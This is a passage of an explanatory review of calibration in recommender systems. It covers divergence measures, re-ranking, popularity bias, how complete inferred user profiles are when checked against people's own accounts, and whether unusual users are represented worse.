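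Steck lists several statistical tests that would account for the small samples, then suggests ignoring the problem because exact tests can take too much computing. Ignoring it may be fine for engineers comparing two algorithms on lists of the same length, but it's a poor basis for claiming that a feed leaves somebody out, especially as the history is a sample too, and a 5% interest is a single click if a person has clicked on 20 things.

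Pooling several days of feeds would give a steadier figure, but it could hide days when the mismatch was large. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023), in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, argue that each session should be calibrated, because people may abandon a service before its feed balances out over several sessions. They cite an experiment in which the quality of recommendations changed users' opinions of a system within about 15 minutes.

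### Other ways to measure the gap

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the history and the feed each with the midpoint between them, then averages the two results. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) gives two reasons to prefer it to KL divergence: it stays finite when an interest in the history is missing from the feed, and it gives the same result if the history and the feed are swapped. For the football follower, it is 0.04, out of a maximum of 0.69. RADio, a set of measures for news feeds by Vrijenhoek and co-authors, uses a version that gives less weight to items lower in the list.

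Earth mover's distance treats the shares as piles of soil and measures how much soil has to move, and how far, to turn one set of piles into the other. Researchers must first decide how far apart the categories are, which is easier for low, medium and high popularity than for football, poetry and bees. If every pair of topics is one unit apart, the distance between the football follower's history and feed is 0.20, because a fifth of the feed's items would need to change topic to match the history.

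These measures can disagree about which of two feeds is better. Suppose two ten-item feeds each have seven football clips. The first also has three poems and nothing about beekeeping. The second has two poems and a video about bees, which gives beekeeping 10% of the feed, twice its share of the person's history. Earth mover's distance is 0.05 for both feeds. Jensen–Shannon divergence is about three times as high for the first feed as for the second, and KL divergence is nearly nine times as high, at 0.19 against 0.02. This is a reason to use KL if the main goal is to prevent interests from disappearing.

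Unlike these totals, a ratio called bias disparity shows which interest lost out. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) uses this ratio, which is an interest's share of the feed minus its share of the history, divided by its share of the history. The football follower's bias disparity is +29% for football, −60% for poetry and −100% for beekeeping.

The sign of the ratio matters because recommenders can err in both directions. Lin and colleagues tested several recommenders on film ratings. In one experiment, limited to action and romance films, action made up 72% of the men's histories. Two methods that rely on similar users or similar films recommended even more action, while a form of matrix factorisation moved the men's recommendations towards an even split. KL divergence would be positive in both cases, so it would not distinguish them. In an experiment that varied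 the size of a group's preference, *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (2018) found that the system amplified shares above 60% but left smaller ones unchanged or reduced them. This effect is milder than in the one-slot case, where even an interest with a 51% share gets every recommendation.

A ratio gives no overall value across categories, as *The Relationship between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration* (2019) points out. For small interests, it also changes sharply with a single item. In a feed of 20 items, an interest that makes up 5% of the person's history scores −100% if no items are about it, zero if one is and +100% if two are.

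The simplest measure counts how many of the person's interests appear in the feed at all. For the football follower, that is two out of three. Anyone can check it by hand, but it's easy to satisfy. A feed with 18 football clips, one poem and one video about bees covers all three interests while giving poetry only a fifth of its share of the person's history.

Researchers haven't agreed on which measure is best. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach's survey describes a comparison of 57 measures on film data. The same four performed best each time, and neither KL nor Jensen–Shannon was among them. But good results on film data don't show that a measure reflects the losses that bother people. For under-representation, the ratio for each interest, together with the number of items it is based on, is more informative than any of the totals.

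### Putting the smaller interests back

Steck also uses the divergence to repair feeds. After the recommender has scored the candidates, a re-ranking step looks for the list with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × total score − λ × divergence

The weight λ (lambda) ranges from 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged, to 1, which ignores the scores. The earlier example of a history that is 70% football and 30% poetry can illustrate its effect. Each football clip scores 0.26, each poem scores 0.24, and the feed has ten slots.

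| Poems in the feed | Total score | Divergence | Best list when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1.13 | below 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0 | above 0.42 |

Adding each poem lowers predicted engagement by 0.02. The first poem reduces the divergence by almost 1, so it is added even when λ is tiny. The third reduces it by much less, so it is added only when λ is large. These thresholds depend on the scale of the scores, so the same λ can have a weak effect in one system and a strong effect in another.

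Real systems can't compare every possible list. Studies commonly use 100 candidates, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of them. Steck's algorithm instead fills the list one slot at a time, always adding the item that most improves the total so far. If none of the candidates is about bees, the list won't include anything about bees, whatever the value of λ.

Steck's proof that this shortcut gets reasonably close to the best list holds only when every position counts equally, according to Kleinberg and colleagues. With weights that decline down the list, the quantity in the proof can be positive or negative, so a promise to reach a certain fraction of the best value has no clear meaning. They switch to a measure based on the Hellinger distance, which can't go negative, and prove that a similar slot-by-slot method achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible overlap when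 each item has one genre. (The football follower's feed has an overlap of 0.95 out of 1 on that measure, which sounds excellent for a feed that has lost one interest and most of another.)

Steck tested re-ranking on MovieLens, counting ratings of four stars or more as plays, which left about 10 million plays by 140,000 users. Accuracy was measured as recall on plays held out from training. For lists of 50 films, a λ of 0.95 cut the average divergence from 0.185 to 0.037, while recall fell only slightly, from 46.4% to 45.3%. For lists of ten, the same λ cut the divergence from 0.677 to 0.065, but recall fell much more, from 20.9% to 12.1%. Even at a λ of 0.999, the divergence for lists of ten was still 0.054, because ten slots can't represent a 3% interest in proportion.

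Before re-ranking, some genres were almost absent from the recommendations of the tenth of users whose lists were worst calibrated. Documentaries, for example, made up about 3% of these users' plays but almost none of their top 50 recommendations. Steck picked these users because their lists were so poor, so the result shows how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is. After re-ranking, their lists matched their histories much more closely.

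Calibrating a long list loses less accuracy than calibrating a short one, so Steck suggests raising λ further down the list. The top then stays almost unchanged, and later items cover the smaller interests. But this means those interests, including the poems, appear where the fewest people will see them.

### A taste for the obscure

The same method works for traits other than topic, such as popularity. Some people listen mostly to hits, while others listen mostly to little-known music. Recommenders tend to show popular items more than users' histories warrant, which is called popularity bias. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* sorts items into a popular head, a middle and an obscure tail, then calibrates each person's feed to the mix of the three in their history.

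Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, criticize the use of those three groups because a feed can replace the biggest hits in the head with the head's least popular songs without changing any group's share. Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, so it can give the same score to a feed that is too mainstream and one that is too obscure.

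Schirmer and colleagues compare the popularity of items in the history and the feed at several points, because two lists can have the same average popularity and still differ. For example, they find the popularity level that 10% of the feed falls below, and check whether 10% of the history falls below it too. Imagine a listener who plays hits half the time and unknown bands the other half. A feed of moderately popular songs could match her average and contain nothing she likes. In that case, 50% of her history would fall below the level instead of 10%, because all the unknown bands are below it.

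Their results differ from the usual account of popularity bias. They tested a widely used neural recommender on two film datasets, a dataset of beer reviews and a dataset of visits to places in Tokyo. On the film and beer data, recommendations were on average slightly less popular than the items in users' histories, and they covered too narrow a range of popularity. On the Tokyo data, the popularity of recommendations already matched users' histories well. Methods that rank popular items lower for every user mostly made the match worse.

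The researchers' own method, SPREE, predicts how far each person's recommendations are from their taste for popular or obscure items, then shifts the model's internal numbers towards one or the other by a matching amount. This reduced the calibration error modestly, by 4% to 16%, when the researchers allowed at most a 10% loss in ranking quality. Applying the same shift to everyone more than doubled the error on two datasets, but worked about as well as SPREE on the larger film dataset. The calibration error measures popularity and not content, so a feed of obscure metal could get a perfect score for someone who loves obscure jazz.

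### What happens when people use calibrated feeds?

Very few researchers have asked users. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach surveyed 53 papers, covering work up to May 2025. Of these, 88% relied only on existing data, which almost always included films. Four papers reported user studies and one reported a live test.

Only one of the user studies, the smallest, looked at interests as topics. Starychfojtu and Peska asked 32 people to rate recipes suggested based on their shopping. Calibrated suggestions did slightly better than those chosen for variety, and both did clearly better than those chosen for similarity alone.

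The other three dealt mainly with popularity. Alves and colleagues showed 500 people film recommendations that gave more room to less popular and low-budget films. A well-tuned version changed what people chose without lowering their opinion of the recommendations, but they did not notice that the list was fairer unless this was explained to them. Ungruh and colleagues found no significant effect on satisfaction among 40 Spotify users, who noticed the difference with only one of two calibration methods. In a study of 56 music listeners by Lesota and colleagues, participants perceived differences between algorithms when asked about a mismatch with their own taste.

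The live test, by Klimashevskaia and colleagues, also calibrated popularity. Less popular items reached more people and the click-through rate didn't fall, so the loss of accuracy in offline tests may not carry over to real use. One reason could be that offline tests count a recommendation as correct only if the person found the item under the old system, so a poem that the football follower would have loved but never saw counts as a mistake.

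These studies don't establish whether people notice when a feed drops one of their smaller interests, or whether they are happier when it returns. Most papers also report only the average mismatch across users, which doesn't show whether it affects everyone or mainly people with unusual tastes.

### When the history is a poor guide

A feed can match a person's history perfectly and still represent them badly, partly because category labels are crude. The 19 genres in MovieLens don't distinguish films made by Deaf people from films about them. If a platform files all religious videos under "religion", then Farah, the progressive Muslim in Brown's example, could click only on progressive videos and receive only conservative ones, and the divergence between her history and her feed would be zero.

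Engineers can use finer labels, and Steck's formula allows separate terms for subgenre or language. Kaya and Bridge, whose work the survey describes, instead divide each person's history into groups of items that seem to reflect one interest, without using labels. But finer categories contain fewer items, which makes the noise worse. If an interest makes up 0.5% of a person's history, a feed would need about 600 items before the chance of missing that interest by luck fell below 5%.

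Histories also go out of date. Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static Calibration*, imagine a woman who read spy thrillers for seven years, then historical novels for one and science fiction for the last two. If she read at a steady pace, 70% of a feed calibrated to her full history would be spy thrillers. To find out how much history to use, they trained recommenders on longer and longer stretches of recent data. Calibration was best with five days of history on a Chinese short-video app and three and a half years on the book site Goodreads. On Goodreads, adding data older than that kept improving accuracy, but not calibration.

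Spotify, whose users' listening histories are mostly music, wanted a better mix of music and podcasts on its home page. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) found that Steck's method worked better with 90 days of history than with only the most recent seven. They then tried a system that chooses the mix for each visit using the time, the device and past listening, and learns from whether the person plays anything. In a live test, people played the podcasts they were shown at a 36.6% higher rate than with the 90-day version, and total listening time was 1.3% higher.

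The Spotify test shows that a fixed average of past behaviour can miss what someone wants at a given moment. It doesn't show whether calibration helps, because both groups had calibrated pages. Spotify's new system aims for the mix most likely to make a person press play, rather than an average of their past behaviour, so a page can match its target exactly and still leave out something the person cares about.

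Editors can also set the target, so what a low divergence means depends on the target chosen. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) adjusted recommendations for readers of the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* to match either the mix of articles its editors had selected or an equal share for every category. The editors' mix made click predictions slightly more accurate, while equal shares generally made them less accurate. When Steck's method aimed for equal shares, the divergence fell from 4.87 to 0.03, but the percentage of available articles that appeared in at least one reader's top ten also fell, from 88% to 77%.

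If someone has watched only romances, a feed of nothing but romances gets a perfect score. Steck warns that calibration may keep such people in a filter bubble, and recommends mixing a little of every genre into the target. If there are ten genres and 10% of the target is split equally among them, the target becomes 91% romance and 1% each of the other nine. This gives people a chance to discover something new, but the added films don't reflect any observed interest.

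The hardest problem is that a person's history depends partly on what the recommender showed them. Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems*, attribute this feedback loop to miscalibrated feeds. By the third round of the earlier example, the football follower's feed had no poems left. That feed has a divergence of 0.59 when compared with all her recorded clicks, which are 84% football and 16% poetry, but zero when compared with only her clicks in the last round, which are all on football.

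Using a short window to avoid stale data therefore makes this problem worse. It drops interests the person has outgrown, but it also drops the evidence of interests that the feed has stopped showing. These look the same in the click record because the clicks stop in both cases. Finding out which happened would require showing her poems again or asking her.

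## How complete are inferred profiles when checked against people's own accounts?

The football follower could say whether she still likes poetry and name interests that never led to a click. Several research teams have shown people the interests that a system inferred about them and asked whether the inferences were right, but fewer have asked what was missing.

Suppose a user has ten interests, and a platform's profile of her lists five: football, poetry, running, cookery and cars. She confirms everything except cars. The profile's precision, the share of inferred interests that are right, is four out of five, or 80%. Its recall, the share of her interests that the system inferred, is four out of ten, or 40%. The profile misses six of her interests, including beekeeping.

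If a researcher only asks her whether each of the five listed interests is right, her answers won't show that beekeeping is missing. With four correct entries, the profile's precision is 80% whether she has four interests or forty. The platform could raise precision to 100% by deleting every entry except football, but if she has ten interests, recall would then be 10%. To measure recall, the researcher also has to ask her which interests are missing from the list.

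Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is low if either is low, so it is 0.53 for the profile with five entries and 0.18 for the one with only football.

### Right about most things, silent about many

Meta has published both kinds of figure. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Instagram and Facebook in which a language model lists a person's interests in plain words, based on their recent activity. Software then checks each interest against the person's history, and the app displays a selection that the person can edit. When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, about 18 each, they called about 88.5% of them accurate, which measures precision only.

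In a separate benchmark, users confirmed or rejected proposed interests and added missing ones. The researchers scored three language models against the resulting lists.

| Model | Precision of first ten interests | Recall of first ten interests | F1 of whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's small specialised model | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Meta's earlier model | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

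A recall of 0.29 sounds as if the specialised model misses 71% of a person, but most of that is due to the length of the list. About eight of its first ten entries are right. If those eight are 29% of someone's interests, the person has about 28 in all, and even ten perfect entries would cover only 36% of them. (The 28 is a rough figure. The same sum gives 31 with Gemini's results and 44 with the earlier model's, although all three models faced the same kind of reference list. Averages over users with lists of different lengths don't divide neatly.)

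The F1 for the whole profile is more informative, although the benchmark doesn't split it into precision and recall. If 80% of the specialised model's full list were right, an F1 of 0.55 would mean a recall of about 42%. If only 60% were right, recall would be about 51%. So the model probably leaves out around half of the interests that people acknowledge. Gemini's recall would be 63% or 85% on the same assumptions. Meta trained the small specialised model to get the first ten entries right. In an earlier cost comparison, Gemini was about 216 times as expensive to run as a model of that size, so some interests are missing from profiles because of the cost of finding them.

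These scores measure the models' raw output, which Meta's system filters before anyone sees it, so the 88.5% paired with any of the recall figures would not describe Instagram.

### When two clicks are not enough

The filter makes profiles more accurate but less complete, because it drops any inferred interest that too few events in the person's history support. Guo and colleagues at Meta tried three settings and compared the remaining interests with a reference profile that a language model had written.

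| Supporting events required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Meta chose a filter that requires three events. If the reference contains 100 interests, each matching at most one entry in the profile, the unfiltered profile has about 66 entries, of which 46 are right and 20 wrong. Requiring three events leaves about 37, of which 29 are right and eight wrong. The filter therefore removes 17 right entries and 12 wrong ones.

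A rule like this is most likely to miss minor interests. If a system reads 40 events and 5% of them concern beekeeping, that is two events, one short of the threshold. Meta's system reduces the risk by selecting events that cover many topics instead of just the latest ones. Users can also type in an interest without any supporting events, but they first have to notice that it's missing.

Recall depends as much on the reference as on the filter. In a third test, with 1,000 users per version and another fixed reference, recall for whole profiles was only 11%. Recall figures should therefore be quoted along with who wrote the list of things to be recalled.

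In *GISTBench*, a benchmark also from Meta, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a history of likes, watch times and skips, name the person's interests, and cite the videos that support each one. The benchmark then checks whether there is enough evidence for each interest, without asking users for a list. The researchers give three reasons for not relying on a list of "true" interests: people who label the same history disagree, what users say differs from what they do, and the names of interests are subjective. They also surveyed 593 users and report that models that did well on the behavioural test tended to do well with users too, with a correlation of 0.67.

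That helps an engineer choose a model, but it reveals little about whether one person's profile is complete, because an interest that left no trace in the history can't count as missing. The benchmark's main dataset is also poorly suited to studying unusual people. To protect privacy, the researchers pooled 30 days of activity from at least ten users who shared the same ten interests, shuffled it, and drew each artificial user from the pool. If only one of ten equally active users keeps bees, beekeeping's share of the pool is about a tenth of its share in that user's own history.

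### Faithful to the record, wrong about the person

Of the interests that Instagram users rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested in them, 29% were passing interests, and 21% were of no interest to them. Requiring more evidence before inferring an interest won't fix the first kind of error, because those users had in fact watched the videos, perhaps dozens of them.

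In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered 1,775 active users of the film site MovieLens an editable description of their taste, which a language model had written from their ratings. Three researchers checked a sample of 100 sets of summaries against the topics that the software had extracted, and 98% matched. But the 216 users who edited their description over eight weeks deleted or completely rewrote more than half of the sentences about films they disliked, though they kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about their long-term favourites. One description said that the user disliked films with Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, and the user removed every name except Moore's.

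Some of the mismatch came from the ratings. One participant had rated films watched with other people, so the ratings partly reflected someone else's choices. Other participants complained that the model drew very specific conclusions from a handful of films. The researchers counted edits but not omissions, so the study has no recall figure. Of the people who could have edited their description, 88% didn't, possibly because they agreed with all of it or never read it.

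Inference can also go wrong because a film has many features besides the ones a person likes it for. In *Towards Evaluating User Profiling Methods Based on Explicit Ratings on Item Features*, Costanzo, Deldjoo and colleagues (2019) asked people to name their favourite films, genres, actors and directors, then used four standard methods to infer the genres, actors and directors from the films alone. Stan Lee, who appears briefly in many Marvel films, was the actor inferred most often for women and second most often for men, although no participant had named him.

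Costanzo and colleagues scored each inferred profile by its cosine similarity to the stated one, which is 100% when two profiles are identical and zero when they have nothing in common. The best method averaged 58% for genres, 17% for directors and 9% for actors. The figure for actors is not as bad as it looks, because a profile can include all of a person's favourites and still score low. If a woman names three favourite actors and her films have 200 cast members between them, a profile that lists all 200 with equal weight has perfect recall but very low precision, and its similarity is only 12%.

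A second comparison was fairer because the researchers cut each inferred profile to the number of entries the person had named. The best results imply that, on average, at most about half of the genres, a fifth of the directors and a tenth of the actors matched. Genres are easier to match partly because there are only 19 of them. A coarse profile will usually match people's own accounts more often but give a recommender less information.

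### Which listeners recognise themselves?

People may accept a description of their taste because it is vague enough to fit almost anyone. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this with decoys, which were descriptions written for other people. Three language models each described the taste of 64 employees of the music service Deezer over the past 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Each employee rated their own 12 descriptions and five decoys from one to seven, without knowing which were which. The researchers measured how much higher the employee rated each of their own descriptions than they typically rated a decoy.

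The real descriptions did better overall. The number of days made little difference, but descriptions written by Llama scored somewhat higher than those by Gemini and DeepSeek. Specialists, whose songs are all fairly alike, recognised themselves more readily than people with broad tastes. Older employees and those who listened to older music also recognised themselves more readily. Whether someone liked hits or obscure tracks made no clear difference, and the gap between men and women was small.

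The advantage for specialists makes sense, because each description was based on just 15 tracks, chosen by taking a person's most-played artists and then their most-played songs. If a listener played 15 rock artists 50 times each and 40 reggae artists 20 times each, reggae would make up more than half of the plays, but all 15 tracks could be rock. One participant did complain that they usually listened to a lot of reggae and that it hadn't come up at all.

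Descriptions based on more rap scored lower with all three models, and those based on more metal scored higher. Metal fans may simply be easier to describe, so the researchers adjusted for each person's long-term genres, the mix of genres in the 15 tracks, age, and how specialised the person's taste was. Rap was still associated with lower scores. The researchers can't tell whether this comes from the models or from poor labels on rap tracks. The study included only 64 people from one company, so the result would need to be tested in a larger group before it could be treated as established.

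Another participant was sad not to see Afrobeat or Carioca funk, a Brazilian dance genre. They loved both but rarely streamed them, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks. Changing the threshold or using a longer history would not have helped, because their streaming lacked evidence of this interest. A recommender could help this person a lot by suggesting good tracks in both genres.

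### From a typed interest to a video

If that listener could type "Carioca funk" into the profile, would the recommendations change? On Instagram they usually do, at least a little. Among people who went on to watch more than ten videos, the average user received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just declared. One video is a low bar, but for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest, content matching their declared interests made up at least 5% of recommendations. (How users received those videos is a separate matter, and the signs are mixed.)

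Most of the engineering in CLEAR goes into what happens after the edit. The system searches for videos on the new interest, raises their scores, and can reserve a few top positions for them. Guo and colleagues at Meta randomly assigned users to versions with progressively more of these components switched off. Removing the score boosts reduced same-day delivery by 8.7 percentage points, removing the reserved positions reduced it by another 11.1, and removing the dedicated search by another 13.7, for a total of 33.5. Each component's share of that total might have been different if they had been removed in another order.

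Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that Instagram would have shown a matching video for roughly 46% of declared interests anyway, although the two measurements defined delivery slightly differently. An interest can therefore be new to the readable profile even though matching videos already appear in the feed. Instagram's ordinary ranking relies on representations that nobody can read, and the displayed list is only a selection from one layer of the system, so an interest missing from the list may still be represented in the user model. It also follows that for about a third of declared interests, writing the interest down would not have been enough to get even one matching video that day.

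The link between good descriptions and good recommendations is weak in other studies too. When Sguerra and colleagues used their descriptions to recommend music, the descriptions people had rated higher produced slightly better recommendations with two of the three models, but no reliable improvement with DeepSeek's. On MovieLens, editing the description had no effect on the recommendations, because the researchers had kept the two separate.

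### Can a reading list reflect someone's values?

Interests are easier to check than values, which platforms rarely list. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests whether book recommendations fit readers' values even when the recommender has no information about those values. It uses ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and hedonism, and a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to them. Doting counted these words in reviews by about 17,600 Goodreads users to rank each user's values, and did the same with the descriptions of the books that four recommenders suggested.

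Kendall's tau measures agreement by comparing how the two rankings order each pair of values. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.24, which Doting calls weak alignment. Ten values make 45 pairs, so if there were no ties, a tau of 0.24 would mean the rankings agreed on about 28 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

Even that may overstate how personal the match is. One of the four recommenders, DeepFM, drew on less than 1% of the catalogue, so it must have recommended much the same books to many readers, yet it still scored 0.13. Reviews and book descriptions probably share some vocabulary regardless of the reader. A comparison with books chosen for other readers, like Deezer's decoys, would show how much of the 0.24 is specific to the individual reader.

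Doting then gave the recommenders the readers' value rankings as an extra input. Alignment rose for three of the four recommenders, by between 5% and 22%, and fell slightly for DeepFM. The method with the largest gain, which recommends what similar readers liked, scored 46% lower on a standard measure of accuracy. Doting first measured the 5% gain as 31%, then noticed that the version with values had trained for much longer and repeated the comparison with equal training. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test used the same value rankings that the recommenders had received.

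The reviewers in the thesis were not asked what they value. Someone who reviews war novels will write about power and security whatever their own priorities are, and a value that a reader holds strongly but never expresses in a review will be missed. The thesis is therefore evidence only about whether two sets of texts resemble each other.

### Earlier audits of adverts and gender

Long before language models wrote profiles of people, some advertising companies let users see the categories used to target them. In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019) collected the profiles of 220 people in Pakistan and the United States from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests they rated from their profiles.

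This is far below Meta's 88.5%, but the difference isn't evidence of progress. "Strongly interested" is a stricter test than "accurate", and the advertising profiles were much longer. Facebook's listed an average of 524 interests per person, and eXelate's listed nine. A company that sells adverts may also tolerate wrong guesses if they cost little.

Bashir and colleagues showed each person 20 interests drawn at random from that person's profiles, so the study did not directly measure omissions. But the profiles that Google, BlueKai and eXelate held on the same person typically overlapped by 25% or less, so either many of the entries were wrong, or each company had missed much of what the others had found, or both. The pages that users could see were also incomplete. Two earlier audits cited in the paper found that Google appeared to infer sensitive traits and let advertisers use them for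 targeting without listing them on the user's page.

Facebook users in general rated their profiles more favourably. In the survey reported in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019), 27% said the site's categories did not represent them accurately. Next TV's *Survey*, a news report on the results, adds that 59% called the categories accurate, with 13% choosing "very accurate" and 46% "somewhat". For political labels, 73% said they were at least somewhat accurate. According to the method note by Pew Research Center (2019), respondents opened their own category page and answered questions about it, and the researchers never saw the accounts. Ratings of a whole page can't be converted into precision or recall, because someone who finds 500 categories "somewhat accurate" might have noticed ten accurate ones or skimmed past 400 inaccurate ones.

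Gender is a single entry in a profile, and the problem is the list of permitted answers. Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, asked 109 Twitter users to look up the gender in their account data, and 19% said it was wrong. It was wrong for six of 24 gay men and two of 25 straight men. The researchers had expected Twitter to label gay men as women more often, and they treat this result as confirmation, but with groups this small, chance would produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction about one time in nine.

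At least three participants were non-binary, and Twitter inferred the wrong gender for all three because it classified users only as male or female. More data about a non-binary user could raise the system's confidence in a wrong label but could not correct it. Similarly, a profile built from a fixed list of interests can't include any that the list lacks, and checking the profile against the same list won't reveal what is missing.

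The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents were recruited through Twitter, and LGBT people were probably over-represented. 61% of respondents didn't know whether they had given Twitter their gender, so some of the "inferences" may have been their own answers. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 1,523 people around the world, also faults these systems for offering only two gender categories.

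### How good is a person's own account?

The comparisons so far treat people's own accounts as the standard for judging profiles, but those accounts are unreliable. Costanzo and colleagues tested this by showing participants a list that mixed popular names with the favourites they had chosen earlier in the same exercise, and asking them to pick out their favourites. Of the 113 paid participants, 25 failed to meet the researchers' standard for this test, which required at least half of their picks to be right. Some were presumably rushing, but all 25 had named their favourites only a short time before.

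Forgetting affects recall most. A person who sees "beekeeping" on a list can confirm it, but may not think of it when asked what is missing. The reference list is then too short, and the profile looks more complete than it is. Suppose the football follower has ten interests and the system finds four. If she remembers only two of the six it missed, her list has six interests, and the measured recall is 67% instead of 40%. People can also make the profile look less complete than it is by adding interests they would like to have. Someone who says they love opera but never plays any might be describing an ambition, or might have trouble finding good opera, as the Deezer employee did with funk.

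The wording of interests also affects the scores. If the profile has "hiking" and the user writes "mountains", a researcher or a language model has to decide whether they match. Meta's benchmark uses a language model. A more lenient judge raises both precision and recall without improving the system. It is also unclear how finely to divide a person's interests. The football follower could list "sport" as one interest or name four clubs, and her recall would change even though she and the profile stayed the same.

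The people who give feedback on their profiles may also differ from those who don't. On MovieLens, the people who edited their description had already been using the site more than the others. After the experiment, Sun and colleagues invited all 216 editors to a survey, and 26 completed it. People who think a profile is hopeless may write an angry comment or leave, and the data include only those who comment.

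Seeing an inferred profile may also change how people describe their own taste. Four MovieLens users described theirs before the new page appeared and again months later. One had first written about going through phases of watching different genres, and later wrote about mainstream comedy, well-acted suspense and following a foreign director's work. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the page helped people express their preferences more clearly. That is possible, but four people without a comparison group aren't enough to show it. If the page did have this effect, the profile influenced the later descriptions, so they aren't an independent check on its completeness.

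Researchers could avoid some of these problems by having people write their own list before they see the profile, and by mixing decoys into the entries they rate. Asking again a few weeks later would help separate passing interests from lasting ones. For its benchmark, Meta asked users what was missing from their profiles, and Deezer used decoys in its study, but neither company reports doing both.

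## Are some groups, and people with unusual tastes, represented worse?

Most of the scores so far are averages over all users, so they can be good even when the same people get poor feeds every day. To find those people, researchers compare women with men, older users with younger ones, and people who have rare tastes with everyone else.

*Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (Ahn and Lin, 2023) proposes separate measures for two problems. A system might give everyone a little more football than they want, or it might keep the total amount of football the same but make everyone's feed more alike, which suits the average user and fails anyone far from average.

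### Shifted feeds and flattened feeds

Ahn and Lin start from miscalibration, which is the KL divergence between a person's history and their feed. They then average everyone's histories and everyone's feeds. *Bias* is the divergence between those two averages, so it shows whether the system as a whole has drifted towards some categories. *Stereotype* shows how much of the variety between people the feeds have lost:

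Stereotype = 1 − (average distance of feeds from the average feed) / (average distance of histories from the average history)

The score is zero if feeds vary between people as much as histories do, one if everyone gets the same mix, and negative if feeds vary more than histories. Distance is the KL divergence averaged over both directions, which the paper mislabels as Jensen–Shannon divergence. The formula compares people with the average of all users, so "stereotype" here doesn't refer to assumptions about groups such as women or pensioners.

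Suppose four users have histories that are 80% football and 20% poetry, and a fifth has a history that is 30% football and 70% poetry. A recommender moves everyone's feed halfway towards the average.

| | Football in history | Football in feed | History's distance from average | Feed's distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 80% | 75% | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| The poetry lover | 30% | 50% | 0.339 | 0.085 |
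| Average of all five | 70% | 70% | 0.089 | 0.022 |

The average amount of football hasn't changed, so bias is zero. The stereotype score is 1 − 0.022/0.089, or about 0.75.

Ahn and Lin also give each person an individual stereotype score, which is their history's distance from average minus their feed's distance from average. The poetry lover scores 0.25, and each of the others scores 0.02. The system moved everyone exactly halfway to the average, but her score is 12 times as high because her history was further from average.

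Three of the paper's other formulas contain mistakes. Ahn and Lin split a person's miscalibration into a "bias effect" and a "variance effect":

Bias effect = D(history, average feed) − D(history, average history)

Variance effect = D(history, feed) − D(history, average feed)

D is the KL divergence. Adding the two effects cancels out the average feed and leaves the person's miscalibration minus their distance from the average history. The poetry lover's miscalibration is 0.08 and her distance from the average history is 0.34, so the two effects add up to −0.26. Because they don't add up to 0.08, they can't be read as two shares of her miscalibration.

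Ahn and Lin's printed formula for bias disparity, the ratio that shows which interests a feed enlarges or shrinks, has its sign reversed. The formula is one minus the ratio of the interest's share of the feed to its share of the history, and they interpret positive values as amplification. If poetry falls from 30% of a history to 10% of a feed, this formula gives +67%, while the version that Lin and colleagues used correctly gives −67%. Ahn and Lin's formula for "inflated diversity", which should show when a feed is more varied than a history, also has its sign reversed. These may be slips in the write-up that did not affect the calculations.

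### Five recommenders on MovieLens

Ahn and Lin tested five recommenders on film ratings from 5,180 MovieLens users, with 20 recommendations per person. On average, miscalibration and bias were both higher for women than for men, and higher for older users than for younger ones. Every recommender also stereotyped older users more than younger ones, but whether women or men were stereotyped more depended on the recommender. Feeds tended to exaggerate genres that the majority group preferred, such as action films and thrillers.

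The researchers used WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, to study individual users. Users with atypical tastes had higher stereotype scores, and their feeds were more varied than their histories. Someone who watches only horror and westerns might also get comedies, because most people like comedies. Yet miscalibration was about the same for typical and atypical users. One possible reason is that atypical users liked fewer genres, so fewer could be left out of their recommendations. A list of 20 films can easily omit several genres for a person with small interests in a dozen, and each omission increases KL divergence.

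Some of the measured stereotyping of atypical users also comes from the measure itself. The individual score starts from the history's distance from average, which is how Ahn and Lin define atypicality. Someone whose history matches the average can only move away from it, so random errors alone would make typical users look less stereotyped than atypical ones. Comparing the proportion of the distance that each person lost would be fairer.

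As a remedy, Ahn and Lin tried oversampling, which means repeating some of the stereotyped users' ratings in the training data so that they count for more.

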